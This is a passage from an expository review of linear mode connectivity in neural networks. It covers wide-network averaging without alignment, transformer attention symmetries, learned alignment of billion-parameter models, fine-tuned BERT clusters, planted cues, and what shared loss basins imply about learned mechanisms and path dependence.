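### Wide networks without alignment

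ResNet-20 needed 32 times its normal width before weight matching brought the barrier close to zero on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 needed 4 times. The usual explanation is that a wider layer has more orderings to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, tested this by averaging separately trained networks without reordering them. The averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the originals. Randomly reordering the networks before averaging also did little harm.

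The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs of networks. The perceptron and VGG-11 were 16 times their normal width, and ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points. Loss barriers are measured on test data and corrected as explained below.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, not aligned | Accuracy, weight matching | Loss, not aligned | Loss, weight matching |
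|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

In three of the four cases, weight matching made the average worse. The results varied a lot between pairs, so this comparison is uncertain. The ResNet-20 figure differs from the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues reached, which suggests that training details matter as well as width.

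The explanation from Ito and colleagues is that two wide networks can run side by side inside their average. Let z_a and z_b be the features that the two networks pass to a layer with weights W_a and W_b. If the averaged network has so far kept both sets of features at half strength, its next layer computes

½(W_a + W_b) × ½(z_a + z_b) = ¼(W_a z_a + W_b z_b + W_a z_b + W_b z_a).

The last two terms are interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's features. They vanish if each network's weights ignore the features of the other, a condition that the researchers call reciprocal orthogonality. If the ReLU also treats the sum of the two signals as it would treat each separately, the pattern continues through the network. A fraction λ of the weight from network A gives, at layer ℓ,

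f_ℓ(average) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(B).

At the midpoint between the weights of two three-layer networks, each output is a quarter of the average of the two original outputs. The predicted class is the same as for the averaged outputs, so accuracy stays high, but confidence falls. In a two-class problem, if the correct class leads by 4 in the averaged outputs, its probability is 98%. At the midpoint, its lead is 1 and its probability is 73%, so the loss is higher even though the prediction is still correct.

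Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the outputs by a constant, called temperature calibration. They chose the constant on 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the rest. As width grew, the features of the averaged network pointed closer to the predicted direction, which supported their account. They attribute the lack of interference to weight matrices that use few of the available directions. When weaker weight decay made the matrices use more directions, the networks no longer connected.

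Without calibration, the loss stayed above its level at the endpoints, so these results do not establish a linear basin under the usual definition. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by the cube root of 4, about 1.59, restores the midpoint's confidence but moves the network off the straight line. A calibrated line there corresponds to a curved path through weight space, much as REPAIR's corrected line did. The tests also used only small tasks, mainly MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, because larger ones would require impractically wide networks.

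Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, looked for orderings of the units that make the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible, whereas weight matching pairs similar units. Their method connected networks with less widening than the earlier tests, which had used 8,192 units per hidden layer in the perceptrons. The calibrated loss also stayed low throughout the triangle formed by the two networks and the sum of their weights.

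Their method even merged a network trained on MNIST with one trained on Fashion-MNIST, and networks trained on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. These networks had learned different tasks, so two networks can be merged into one set of weights without being relabelled copies of the same solution. Low calibrated loss between wide networks is therefore weak evidence that SGD keeps finding the same solution.

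### Networks without interchangeable units

If unit order is what separates trained networks, networks whose units are not interchangeable should connect without alignment. This prediction can be tested without searching for an ordering. In 2024, Lim and colleagues built such networks by fixing some of each unit's incoming weights at random constants and training the rest. The fixed positions differ between units, and all runs share the same constants, so swapping two units changes what the network computes.

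Some designs of this kind produce low-loss straight lines between separate runs, while others don't. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain the failures by looking at the data as well as the weights. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the first unit can read only the first input while the second can read only the second. Although the units have different connections, either can compute what the other computes on this data. Separate runs can therefore still learn the same two features but swap which unit holds which.

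Now suppose the second input is always a tenth of the first, and the network needs one unit to compute 3 times the first input and another to reproduce that input unchanged. If the unit that reads the first input computes the multiple of 3, its weight is 3 and the other unit's is 10, for a total squared weight of 109. If the roles are reversed, the weights are 1 and 30 and the total is 901. Both arrangements fit the data, but weight decay strongly favours the first. Bürgin and colleagues call units identifiable when separate runs consistently give them the same roles. They measure this by the smallest weights a unit needs to compute a given function on the inputs it receives. Their theory analyses one layer at a time and mostly assumes that the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

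A barrier between two networks of this kind therefore does not prove that unit order is irrelevant, because the units may still be interchangeable on the data. The successful designs are evidence that unit order is a major obstacle, but they are less direct evidence about ordinary networks, because the constants shared by all runs might also lead the runs towards the same part of weight space.

### The extra symmetries of transformers

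Reordering units is not enough to align transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their attention layers let each token draw on information from others. A layer has several parallel heads, and each head scores a pair of tokens x and x′ using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K:

score = (xW_Q)(x′W_K)ᵀ.

A head's attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and compensating in W_K doesn't change what the head computes. With single numbers instead of matrices, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give a product of 6, as do 6 and 1. Averaging these two copies gives weights of 4 and 2, whose product is 8, so the average computes a different function. Reordering can't fix this, because each copy has only one query weight and one key weight. The matrices that determine what a head passes on can be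 changed in the same way.

Heads can also swap places. In many transformers, one can also rotate the whole residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, as long as every layer that reads from it or writes to it rotates to match. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of several subnetworks, has another symmetry because one can reorder the subnetworks along with the part that chooses between them. Researchers have begun to study linear connectivity in these models too.

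An attention head's freedom depends on how the model encodes token order. Tran and colleagues proved that sinusoidal encodings, which add a position signal to the input, leave the freedom of the query and key matrices intact. Rotary encodings, which many current language models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so only transformations that commute with those rotations still cancel. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the transformation's free parameters from 4,096 to 64. The head's other matrices keep their full freedom.

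The continuous part of the alignment matters. Tran and colleagues retrained only the first attention layer of six-layer models from new random weights, with the rest shared and frozen. Matching the order of the four heads left between 62% and 91% of the original loss barrier. Aligning the matrices inside each head as well reduced it to about 7% to 12%. Four heads have only 24 possible orderings, and a check of all of them showed that the algorithm usually chose one of the best few.

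Whole models retrained from different random weights connected without a loss barrier only on small datasets. Pairs trained on ImageNet or on larger text datasets such as WikiText-103 still had barriers between them, even after extensive trials of head orderings and random seeds. Results from partly retrained models are therefore poor evidence about separate runs, because the two models in each pair share most of their weights.

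### Learning to align large pretrained models

Tran and colleagues aligned weights without using data. In 2025, Theus and colleagues instead used gradient descent to adjust the symmetry transformations of one transformer, lowering the loss on the line between it and another. They demonstrated this on models with up to tens of millions of weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to much larger models. They started from weight matching, kept its ordering of heads and hidden units, and learned the rotations and other continuous transformations. At each step, they picked a random point on the line between the models, computed the loss there on a mini-batch, and adjusted the transformations of both models to reduce it.

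The table shows the loss barriers measured for vision transformers (ViT) on ImageNet and Pythia language models on WikiText. The number after "Pythia" is the model's approximate weight count.

| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned, one model | Learned, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
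| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Weight matching achieved almost nothing on these models, while learned alignment removed most of the barrier. The failures that Tran and colleagues reported on large datasets may therefore have come partly from the search, although the two teams used different models. Learned alignment also left a barrier of only 0.18 between two Pythia models of 6.9 billion weights, but 1.53 between two OLMo models of 7 billion weights. Size alone evidently doesn't decide the outcome. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, starting weights and optimisation may also matter.

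The paired models differed in more than their random seeds. In each Pythia pair, one model trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a version with duplicates removed. In each vision transformer pair, one model had extra training on a larger image dataset. A pair of language models with 1.8 billion weights, trained on entirely different text collections, still had a barrier of 0.55 after alignment. Li and Shen call the models independently trained but do not say whether their starting weights differed. Shared starting weights could have made the models easier to align, although the branching experiments showed that they do not guarantee a low barrier.

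A small loss barrier can still come with a large drop in accuracy. After alignment, ViT-Large classified 86% and 83% of test images correctly at the two ends of the line, but only 69% at the worst point between them. That drop is far outside the 2-point tolerance used for smaller classifiers, though without alignment accuracy at the worst point was about 0.1%. For Pythia with a billion weights, accuracy fell from 84% for the original model to 64% for the merged one on a set of science questions, and from 57% to 37% on easy school science questions.

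### Peaks near the ends of the line

Measuring the Pythia barriers from the ends of the line also understates the height of the hills. Li and Shen report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, at eleven points between each pair of models. For the 6.9-billion-weight pair, it was about 13 at both ends, fell to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, rose to 15.7 in the middle, and fell to 9.8 before the far end. The loss barrier is 0.18 measured from the ends, but 0.48 measured from the two low points. For the pair that Li and Shen call Pythia-70M, these figures are 0.06 and 0.45. The convexity gap described in the first section was designed to detect this problem.

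The dips in perplexity probably come from the alignment procedure, since perplexity rose from the first step along the line before alignment. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText. This training can adapt the mixtures to WikiText but not the original models, because the learned transformations can't change what the original models compute. Comparing the midpoint with the originals therefore favors the midpoint and understates how separated the original models are.

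Kiss and colleagues found a small rise in test accuracy with a similar shape near the ends of the line, although their alignment used no data. They named it BUMP, for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak". Between ResNet-20 networks aligned by weight matching, the average gain grew from 0.05 percentage points at 4 times the normal width to 0.18 points at 16 times. The gain was negligible at the normal width and at twice that width, where large barriers remained.

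The gain depends on the direction of movement. Moving the same distance towards random weights produced no gain at those points, and neither did a stricter control in which the researchers flipped the sign of the difference between the two networks for a random half of the weights. Without alignment, accuracy at the chosen points fell slightly. But the improved network's corrected answers matched the distant network's predictions hardly more often than they matched those of an unrelated third network. Moving one network towards another aligned network therefore seems to improve the first without copying the second's answers.

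For the ResNets, a gain of 0.18 points makes little difference to a test with a 2-point tolerance. The effect was larger in partly trained networks and reached about 1.6 points after the researchers deleted 95% of the weights. In such cases, it is safer to report the whole curve or the convexity gap than a single barrier measured from the ends.

### A real separation or a failed search

If a barrier remains after alignment, the networks may be in separate basins under every symmetry, or the search may have missed the transformation that connects them. A failed search does not show which is true, and Sharma and colleagues decline to count it as evidence either way.

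In several cases, the search clearly missed a better alignment. Orderings from finished networks worked on early checkpoints and pruned networks where direct matching had failed. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models can achieve no more than a suitable transformation of one, because a transformation common to both cancels out. Yet the barrier for ViT-Base was 1.05 when they transformed one model and 0.82 when they transformed both. The difference came from easier optimisation, so at least that part of the one-sided barrier was a failure of the search.

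Showing that a separation is real is much harder, because it requires knowing every symmetry of the architecture and ruling out every transformation. Tran and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete description of the symmetries across the layers of deep models, or a general way to certify that an alignment is the best possible. Exhaustive checks are feasible only for tiny networks, such as the hand-built ones in the previous section. The large barrier between the OLMo models could be a real separation, or it could shrink if a search found a better alignment.

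Learned alignment raises the opposite worry, that it might create a connection instead of revealing one. The transformations preserve what the two endpoint models compute, but they have many adjustable parameters. For the billion-weight Pythia model, the rotation of the residual stream and the transformations of the matrices that carry each head's output already involve more than 10 million. Gradient descent adjusts these parameters to find copies of the two models with a low-loss line between them.

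Whether this line shows a shared basin depends on which copies count as the same network. Apart from reflections, one can apply a rotation or an invertible transformation gradually without changing the loss. Learned alignment in effect moves each model along a flat valley until a straight low-loss line connects the two. Once the units and heads are in matching order, the full route between the original models is a curved low-loss path. This path is evidence for a single linear basin only if all points reached by such moves count as the same network, which is a looser definition than Entezari and colleagues had in mind.

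The data used for the alignment also limits the claim. Li and Shen measured their barriers on held-out text, which guards against memorising the training examples, but that text came from WikiText, the same source they used to learn the alignment. The Pythia models had trained on the much broader Pile. A low barrier on WikiText does not establish a low barrier in the loss on the Pile, which the original runs were trained to reduce. The merged models at the midpoint also scored poorly on science questions, which suggests that they had lost much of what the original models had learned. Measuring the barrier on the original training data, and repeating the alignment with models known to have different starting weights, would test the single-basin claim more directly.

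## What sharing a basin says about what networks learn

Researchers often assume that networks in the same linear basin have learned roughly the same thing, and treat a barrier between two networks as a sign that they have learned something different. Relabelled copies of one network are an exception, because they compute the same function but can still have a barrier between them. For other networks, researchers have to compare predictions as well as the loss along the line between them.

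### Disagreement within a run and between runs

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random weights. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. To find the source of these differences, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured the disagreement between two networks, which is the share of test images they label differently.

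Three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Checkpoints from a single training run had similar weights and predictions, while finished networks from separate runs had almost perpendicular weight vectors, and their predictions differed much more often.

The amount of disagreement to expect depends on accuracy. If two networks each have accuracy a on a task with C classes and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on a share

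d = 2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

of the images. With ten classes, this is 18.9% for networks that are 90% accurate and 57.6% for networks that are 64% accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the error rate before they compared methods. Even separate runs stayed below the limit for unrelated errors, so they shared some of their mistakes.

The researchers also sampled new networks around one trained network, for example by moving its weights in random directions or by drawing weights from a distribution fitted to the last steps of training. The sampled networks made predictions similar to the original's. The researchers measured how much predicted probabilities varied across five networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The measure was 0.384 for networks from separate runs, 0.153 for networks from one run, and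 between 0.034 and 0.155 for the sampled networks.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the basin. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and much of their training, which could make them similar even if a barrier lies between them. The sampled networks all started from a finished solution, so they may have covered only a small part of its basin.

A related test repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during each run to try to reach several solutions. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 networks from different cycles of one run differed less from each other than networks from separate runs did. Restarting the learning rate can put a barrier between two checkpoints, as it did for VGG-16 in 2018, but it evidently doesn't make them as different as a new random start does.

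A curved low-loss path between two networks is much weaker evidence that they compute similar functions than a straight one. Fort and colleagues built a curved path between two separately trained networks. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along it, but the predictions changed from those of one network to those of the other. So if a basin is any connected region below a given loss, two networks in the same basin can compute quite different functions.

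### How much variety fits in one basin

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, asked how well an ensemble can do if all its members share a linear basin. They trained a ResNet-20 past the onset of stability, then made five copies and trained each with a different data order. To check that the finished copies shared a basin, they took random weighted averages of the five sets of weights and compared each resulting network's accuracy with the same weighted average of the copies' accuracies. On CIFAR-100, the averaged networks were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the copies' average, while networks averaged from five separate runs were 68 points less accurate than those runs' average.

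The branched ensembles were less accurate than ensembles of separate runs. Lion and colleagues then tried to bring knowledge from other basins into one basin by distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's predicted probabilities. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train five networks from different random weights.
2. Take a checkpoint of the first network from after its onset of stability.
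3. From this checkpoint, train one new copy for each of the other four networks. The loss gives a weight of 0.8 to matching that network's outputs and 0.2 to the correct labels.
4. Combine the copies with the first network into an ensemble.

The distilled copies still shared a basin. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the average member and of the ensemble. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

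| Five ResNet-20 networks | CIFAR-100: member | CIFAR-100: ensemble | Tiny ImageNet: member | Tiny ImageNet: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.44 | 78.15 | 55.36 | 62.85 |
| One basin, branched | 73.53 | 75.92 | 55.80 | 59.83 |
| One basin, distilled | 75.33 | 77.56 | 58.69 | 62.61 |
| Separate runs, distilled | 75.20 | 78.42 | 58.65 | 63.29 |

Distillation closed most of the gap. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough variety for an ensemble almost as good as one drawn from several, although ordinary training doesn't find that variety. To test whether distillation simply improves any network, they also distilled the separate runs. Ensembles of those runs improved by less than half a point, which they took as evidence that the larger gain within one basin came from the knowledge of other basins.

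The accuracy of the individual members suggests the more modest conclusion that distillation closed the gap by making each member more accurate, with no sign that it made the members more different from one another. On CIFAR-100, averaging predictions added 4.7 points to the members' own accuracy for separate runs, 2.4 for the branched copies and 2.2 for the distilled ones. In the control, distillation also made the members from separate runs more accurate but reduced the gain from averaging to 3.2 points, which is consistent with this conclusion. The gain from averaging measures variety only indirectly, but Lion and colleagues also measured variety directly and found that it fell as the copies became better connected.

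The results were less clear for small vision transformers. On Tiny ImageNet, the distilled ensemble reached 42.3%, compared with 39.5% for the branched ensemble and 44.1% for separate runs.

Reordering hidden units is another way to bring separate runs into one basin, and it leaves their functions unchanged. Lion and colleagues aligned all five ResNet-20 networks together, but random averages of the CIFAR-100 networks were still 41 points less accurate than the individual networks. They concluded that reordering can't put a whole ensemble into one basin, although failing to find such a reordering doesn't prove that none exists. If the strong version of the single-basin conjecture holds in wider networks, every function that SGD typically finds has a copy in one shared basin. We then couldn't infer which of those functions a network computes from the fact that it is in that basin.

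### Image classifiers fine-tuned from one network

Fine-tuning gave early support to the idea that networks in one basin are alike. In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but they did find barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when those networks started from the same random weights.

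They also estimated the width and flatness of the basin shared by each pair of fine-tuned networks, using their formal definition of a basin. On photographs, the average test error in the basin was 21.1%, and the error at individual points differed from this average by about 0.4 percentage points. Two networks trained from scratch did not share a basin under any reasonable threshold.

The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes and had similar features, the intermediate signals a network computes from an image. The table shows feature similarity on chest X-rays, where identical features score 1.

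| Part of the network | Two fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and pretrained | Two trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.002 |
| First block | 0.823 | 0.459 | 0.009 |
| Second block | 0.605 | 0.290 | 0.000 |
| Third block | 0.409 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| Fourth block | 0.163 | 0.045 | 0.042 |

The shared starting point could explain both the similar features and the missing barrier, so the correlation doesn't establish that the basin determines the features. Similarity fell to 0.163 in the last block, where features are most specific to the task. Two networks in one basin can therefore process an image quite differently in their later layers, even when they share a starting point.

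Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from earlier in pretraining. Accuracy stopped improving after about checkpoint 10 on sketches, but kept improving until about checkpoint 60 on photographs and clip art. They suggest that a checkpoint becomes a good starting point once pretraining has entered its final basin. But if entering that basin explained the whole effect, we would expect accuracy on all three tasks to level off at about the same checkpoint.

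### Text classifiers that split into clusters

Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that fine-tuning from one pretrained network doesn't always lead to one basin. They studied copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on three tasks:

- **MNLI:** Decide whether one sentence follows from another. They compared 100 copies.
- **QQP:** Decide whether two questions are duplicates. They compared 100 copies.
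- **CoLA:** Decide whether a sentence is acceptable English. They compared 48 copies.

The copies for each task differed only in data order and, for MNLI and QQP, in the random starting weights of the final classification layer. For each pair of networks, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 held-out examples at every tenth of the straight line between them. They then grouped the networks by the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line. On each task, the networks fell into two clusters, with much larger gaps between the clusters than within the main one.

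They compared the clusters on test sets designed to expose shortcuts. One, part of a collection called HANS, contains sentence pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The words are the same, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A network that only checks for shared words gets such pairs wrong. The table gives the average scores of the two clusters. For QQP and CoLA, a perfect classifier would score 1.

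| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary examples | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, scrambled word order | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, unfamiliar sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster contained 12 networks, and the best of them scored about 16% on the word-overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these networks treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Networks in the larger cluster were more prone to a different shortcut, labeling any complete phrase from the first sentence as implied by it. Such a network might label "The train was late" as implied by "If the train was late, they walked". This shortcut requires recognizing some sentence structure, so Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster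 as aware of syntax.

Random guessing would score 50% on the word-overlap pairs, so even the networks in the larger cluster mostly relied on the shortcut. Their scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points. A network's basin therefore predicts only part of its behaviour here.

The other tasks give weaker evidence. Relative to the spread within each cluster, the QQP clusters differed more on ordinary questions than on scrambled ones, so one cluster may just contain slightly better classifiers. The smaller CoLA cluster contained only one network, though it did better on unfamiliar sources than any of the other 47.

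Juneja and colleagues also found that the loss on the word-overlap pairs varied along the low-loss lines inside a cluster. On the line between two of the networks that relied most on word overlap, this loss was lower than at either end, although accuracy didn't consistently rise. The basin therefore seems to contain networks that handle these pairs better than the ones SGD found there. When the researchers joined a network from each cluster by a curved path, the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, but the loss on the word-overlap pairs peaked along the way.

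Unit order is unlikely to explain the clusters. The researchers tried to align the units within each attention head, but the alignment method kept the existing order. They acknowledge that a better ordering might exist, but the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so their units probably still corresponded.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did better than BERT's on the word-overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as large. A barrier between two fine-tuned models therefore doesn't always mean that they use recognisably different strategies. For BERT, training the final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest reduced both the barriers and the clustering.

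More recently, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, studied a 421-million-weight model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They fine-tuned it four times on the same data with different random seeds. Along the line between two of the resulting networks, accuracy dropped by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the usual 2-point tolerance for sharing a basin. Yet two such networks gave different answers to 9.5% of the test questions. At their levels of accuracy, unrelated errors would have produced disagreement on at least 22%, so the networks' errors overlapped, but the networks were not interchangeable. Another language model had labelled the synthetic data, and all the networks came from one base model, so the figures may not carry over to other settings.

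### Mechanisms and planted cues

Disagreement doesn't show why two networks answer differently. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing the input attributes that networks rely on. They call a network invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute at random doesn't increase the loss, and two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes from a given list. For example, a network that recognises cows by their shape is invariant to the background, while one that recognises them by the surrounding grass isn't.

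The researchers planted cues in images to control what a network was likely to learn. In one dataset, they added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that depended on the correct class. Networks tend to learn such simple cues rather than the objects themselves. At test time, the researchers removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it in place and swapped the underlying image for one from another class.

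They then looked for low-loss paths between ResNet-18 networks trained with and without boxes. Curved paths were easy to find, but straight paths had barriers even after they matched the networks' units by activity.

Another experiment trained a network on images with boxes, then fine-tuned it on images without them. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the network stopped relying on the box. If the box had predicted the class perfectly during the original training, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates. In that case, the network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so it had to learn a new way to classify them.

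Lubana and colleagues used this pattern to design a fine-tuning method that adds two terms to the usual loss. One raises the loss at random points on the straight line back to the original network, up to a limit of 1. The other penalises differences between a class's average features on images with the box and on images without it. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 when 60% of the original training images had a box. All methods used the same 2,500 images without boxes. In the last column, the correct answer is the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

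| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in place | Box moved | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| With the two extra terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks classified images without boxes about as well as the new method's network did, but they followed the box whenever there was one, which testing only on clean images would not have revealed. The new method almost completely removed the dependence on the box. This only partly supports a link between barriers and mechanisms, because the second term directly trains the network to ignore the box. The researchers found that both terms were important, with the barrier term pushing the network towards a different mechanism and the feature term selecting which one.

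### What a barrier implies about mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss networks can't be linearly connected "up to architectural symmetries", their mechanisms must differ. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. Without the symmetry condition, the two-unit network from the section on permutation symmetry and its swapped copy would be a counterexample, because they compute the same function despite the barrier between them.

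The researchers accounted only for reordering in their experiments because they thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter for networks trained with SGD. That assumption is doubtful for transformers, given what Tran and colleagues later found about the symmetries inside attention heads.

The pair of hand-built networks from the same section is a harder case. They compute identical functions in different layers, and no reordering connects them linearly. Read literally, the conjecture is false for this pair unless moving a computation to another layer also counts as a symmetry. But Lubana and colleagues focus on networks that SGD finds, and SGD may never find such a pair.

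The conjecture also implies that any two networks with the same invariances are linearly connected after a suitable alignment. Yet ResNet-20 networks of normal width, trained on the same images, still have a barrier after weight matching. If the conjecture is right, either a better alignment exists or the networks differ in some attribute that nobody has tested. Researchers can always propose another attribute, so the conjecture is hard to refute. A measured barrier is therefore a good reason to look for a difference in mechanism, but it doesn't establish one.

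Lubana and colleagues don't claim the converse, that linearly connected networks must share a mechanism, and a model with two weights shows why. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the inputs be a cue c and a shape s, both equal to y throughout the training data. The model predicts w₁c + w₂s, so its mean squared error on the training data is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The error is zero at (1, 0), where the model uses only the cue, at (0, 1), where it uses only the shape, and everywhere on the straight line between them. The landscape is convex, so there is only one linear basin. If the cue becomes random at test time, the error is 2 for the model that uses only the cue and 0 for the model that uses only the shape.

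Larger networks behave similarly. Khan and colleagues trained four specialists from the same base model as before, each on extra data that taught it a different skill, such as ignoring instructions planted in the text. A model with the average of the specialists' weights kept 52% of their gains in these skills, and its accuracy on general questions was 1.7 points higher than the plain fine-tuned model's. This average is only one point among the four networks, but the result suggests that networks can differ in their skills without a large barrier between them.

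### The argument from path dependence

Training is path dependent if accidents such as the order of the data affect how the finished network behaves. Loss basins offer one explanation of how this could happen, in three premises:

1. Small accidents early in training decide which basin a run enters.
2. The run stays in that basin for the rest of training.
3. The basin determines how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

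If all three premises hold, what researchers learn about one network may not be true of another trained by the same recipe. But they could learn a lot about a finished network by checking it halfway through training, and a small early change to training could have lasting effects. If late learning instead replaces what the network learned first, separate runs may end up alike, and early checks would no longer help predict the finished network. The answer may differ between tasks and architectures, and consistency between runs may vary independently of consistency within a run.

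The 2025 perturbation experiments by Kwok and colleagues are good evidence for the first premise if "basin" means a linear basin without relabelling. Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that two runs on graphics processors could end with different predictions even if they shared their starting weights and mini-batches. On TPUs, another type of chip, such runs learned exactly the same function. It is less certain that early accidents still determine the basin after the best possible relabelling.

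The branching experiments support the second premise, at least once training becomes stable. Juneja and colleagues followed their QQP classifiers through fine-tuning and found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, while some near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster. An early check would therefore be more reliable for central networks than for borderline ones.

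The third premise, that networks in the same basin behave alike, is the weakest. On MNLI, the two clusters' average scores on word-overlap pairs differed by 20 points, but scores also varied widely within the larger cluster. The 2026 fine-tuned networks gave different answers even though the barrier between them was only 0.7 points. The conjecture of Lubana and colleagues doesn't support the premise, because it concerns networks that can't be linearly connected, not networks in the same basin.

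Training can be path-dependent even within a single basin. In the model with two weights, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.1) ends at (1, 0) and relies on the cue, while one that starts at (−0.1, 0.9) ends at (0, 1) and relies on the shape. Both runs stay in the same convex basin, yet the starting weights determine how the model behaves when the cue changes. Low barriers between runs are therefore not evidence that the details of training are unimportant.

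### Path dependence in fine-tuned language models

One extension of the argument is that fine-tuning large language models should be path dependent, because their pretraining stops while they are still improving. It relies on the contrast between BERT, whose fine-tuned copies split into clusters, and RoBERTa, whose copies didn't. On this view, longer pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuned copy uses it. With less pretraining, several sets work about equally well on the training data, and which one a copy uses depends on random details. Copies that use different sets could then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

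This prediction is speculative, and it assumes ordinary learning rates, since a very large one can push even a thoroughly pretrained model out of its basin. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in their training objective and settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining length. Later evidence is mixed. In the perturbation experiments, more pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small image classifiers but sometimes less stable in language models. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to fine-tune many copies from several checkpoints of one pretraining run, then compare their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and the barriers between them.

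### Applying findings from one network to another

Researchers who study how trained networks work often describe what particular units do. A claim about the tenth unit in a layer generally won't hold for a network from a separate training run, even if both networks compute the same function, because the units may be in a different order. Researchers have to align the two networks' units first, or state the finding in terms that don't depend on unit order, such as "the network ignores the background".

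Even then, a low barrier between two networks isn't enough to apply a finding from one to the other. The word-overlap pairs and the planted boxes revealed differences that didn't show up in ordinary test accuracy, so it is safer to repeat the relevant test on each network. Repeating the analysis on several seeds also shows how much a finding depends on the run. A few seeds wouldn't be enough for the MNLI classifiers, because only 12 of the 100 networks were in the smaller cluster, and a random sample of five would miss that cluster about half the time.

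Averaging the weights of two networks in one basin raises a similar problem. The average can have a low loss and still rely on a mixture of their mechanisms. In the two-weight model, the average of the cue model and the shape model has no training error, but its error is 0.5 when the cue becomes random. A finding about either original network may not hold for the average, even though the loss never rises between the two networks.

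Before relying on a check halfway through training, one can measure the property at the midpoint and end of several complete runs. If the midpoint measurements predict how the finished networks differ, the check is useful whether or not those networks lie in separate basins. If they don't, the property can still change after the midpoint, even if the run has already settled into its final basin, because the network keeps learning.
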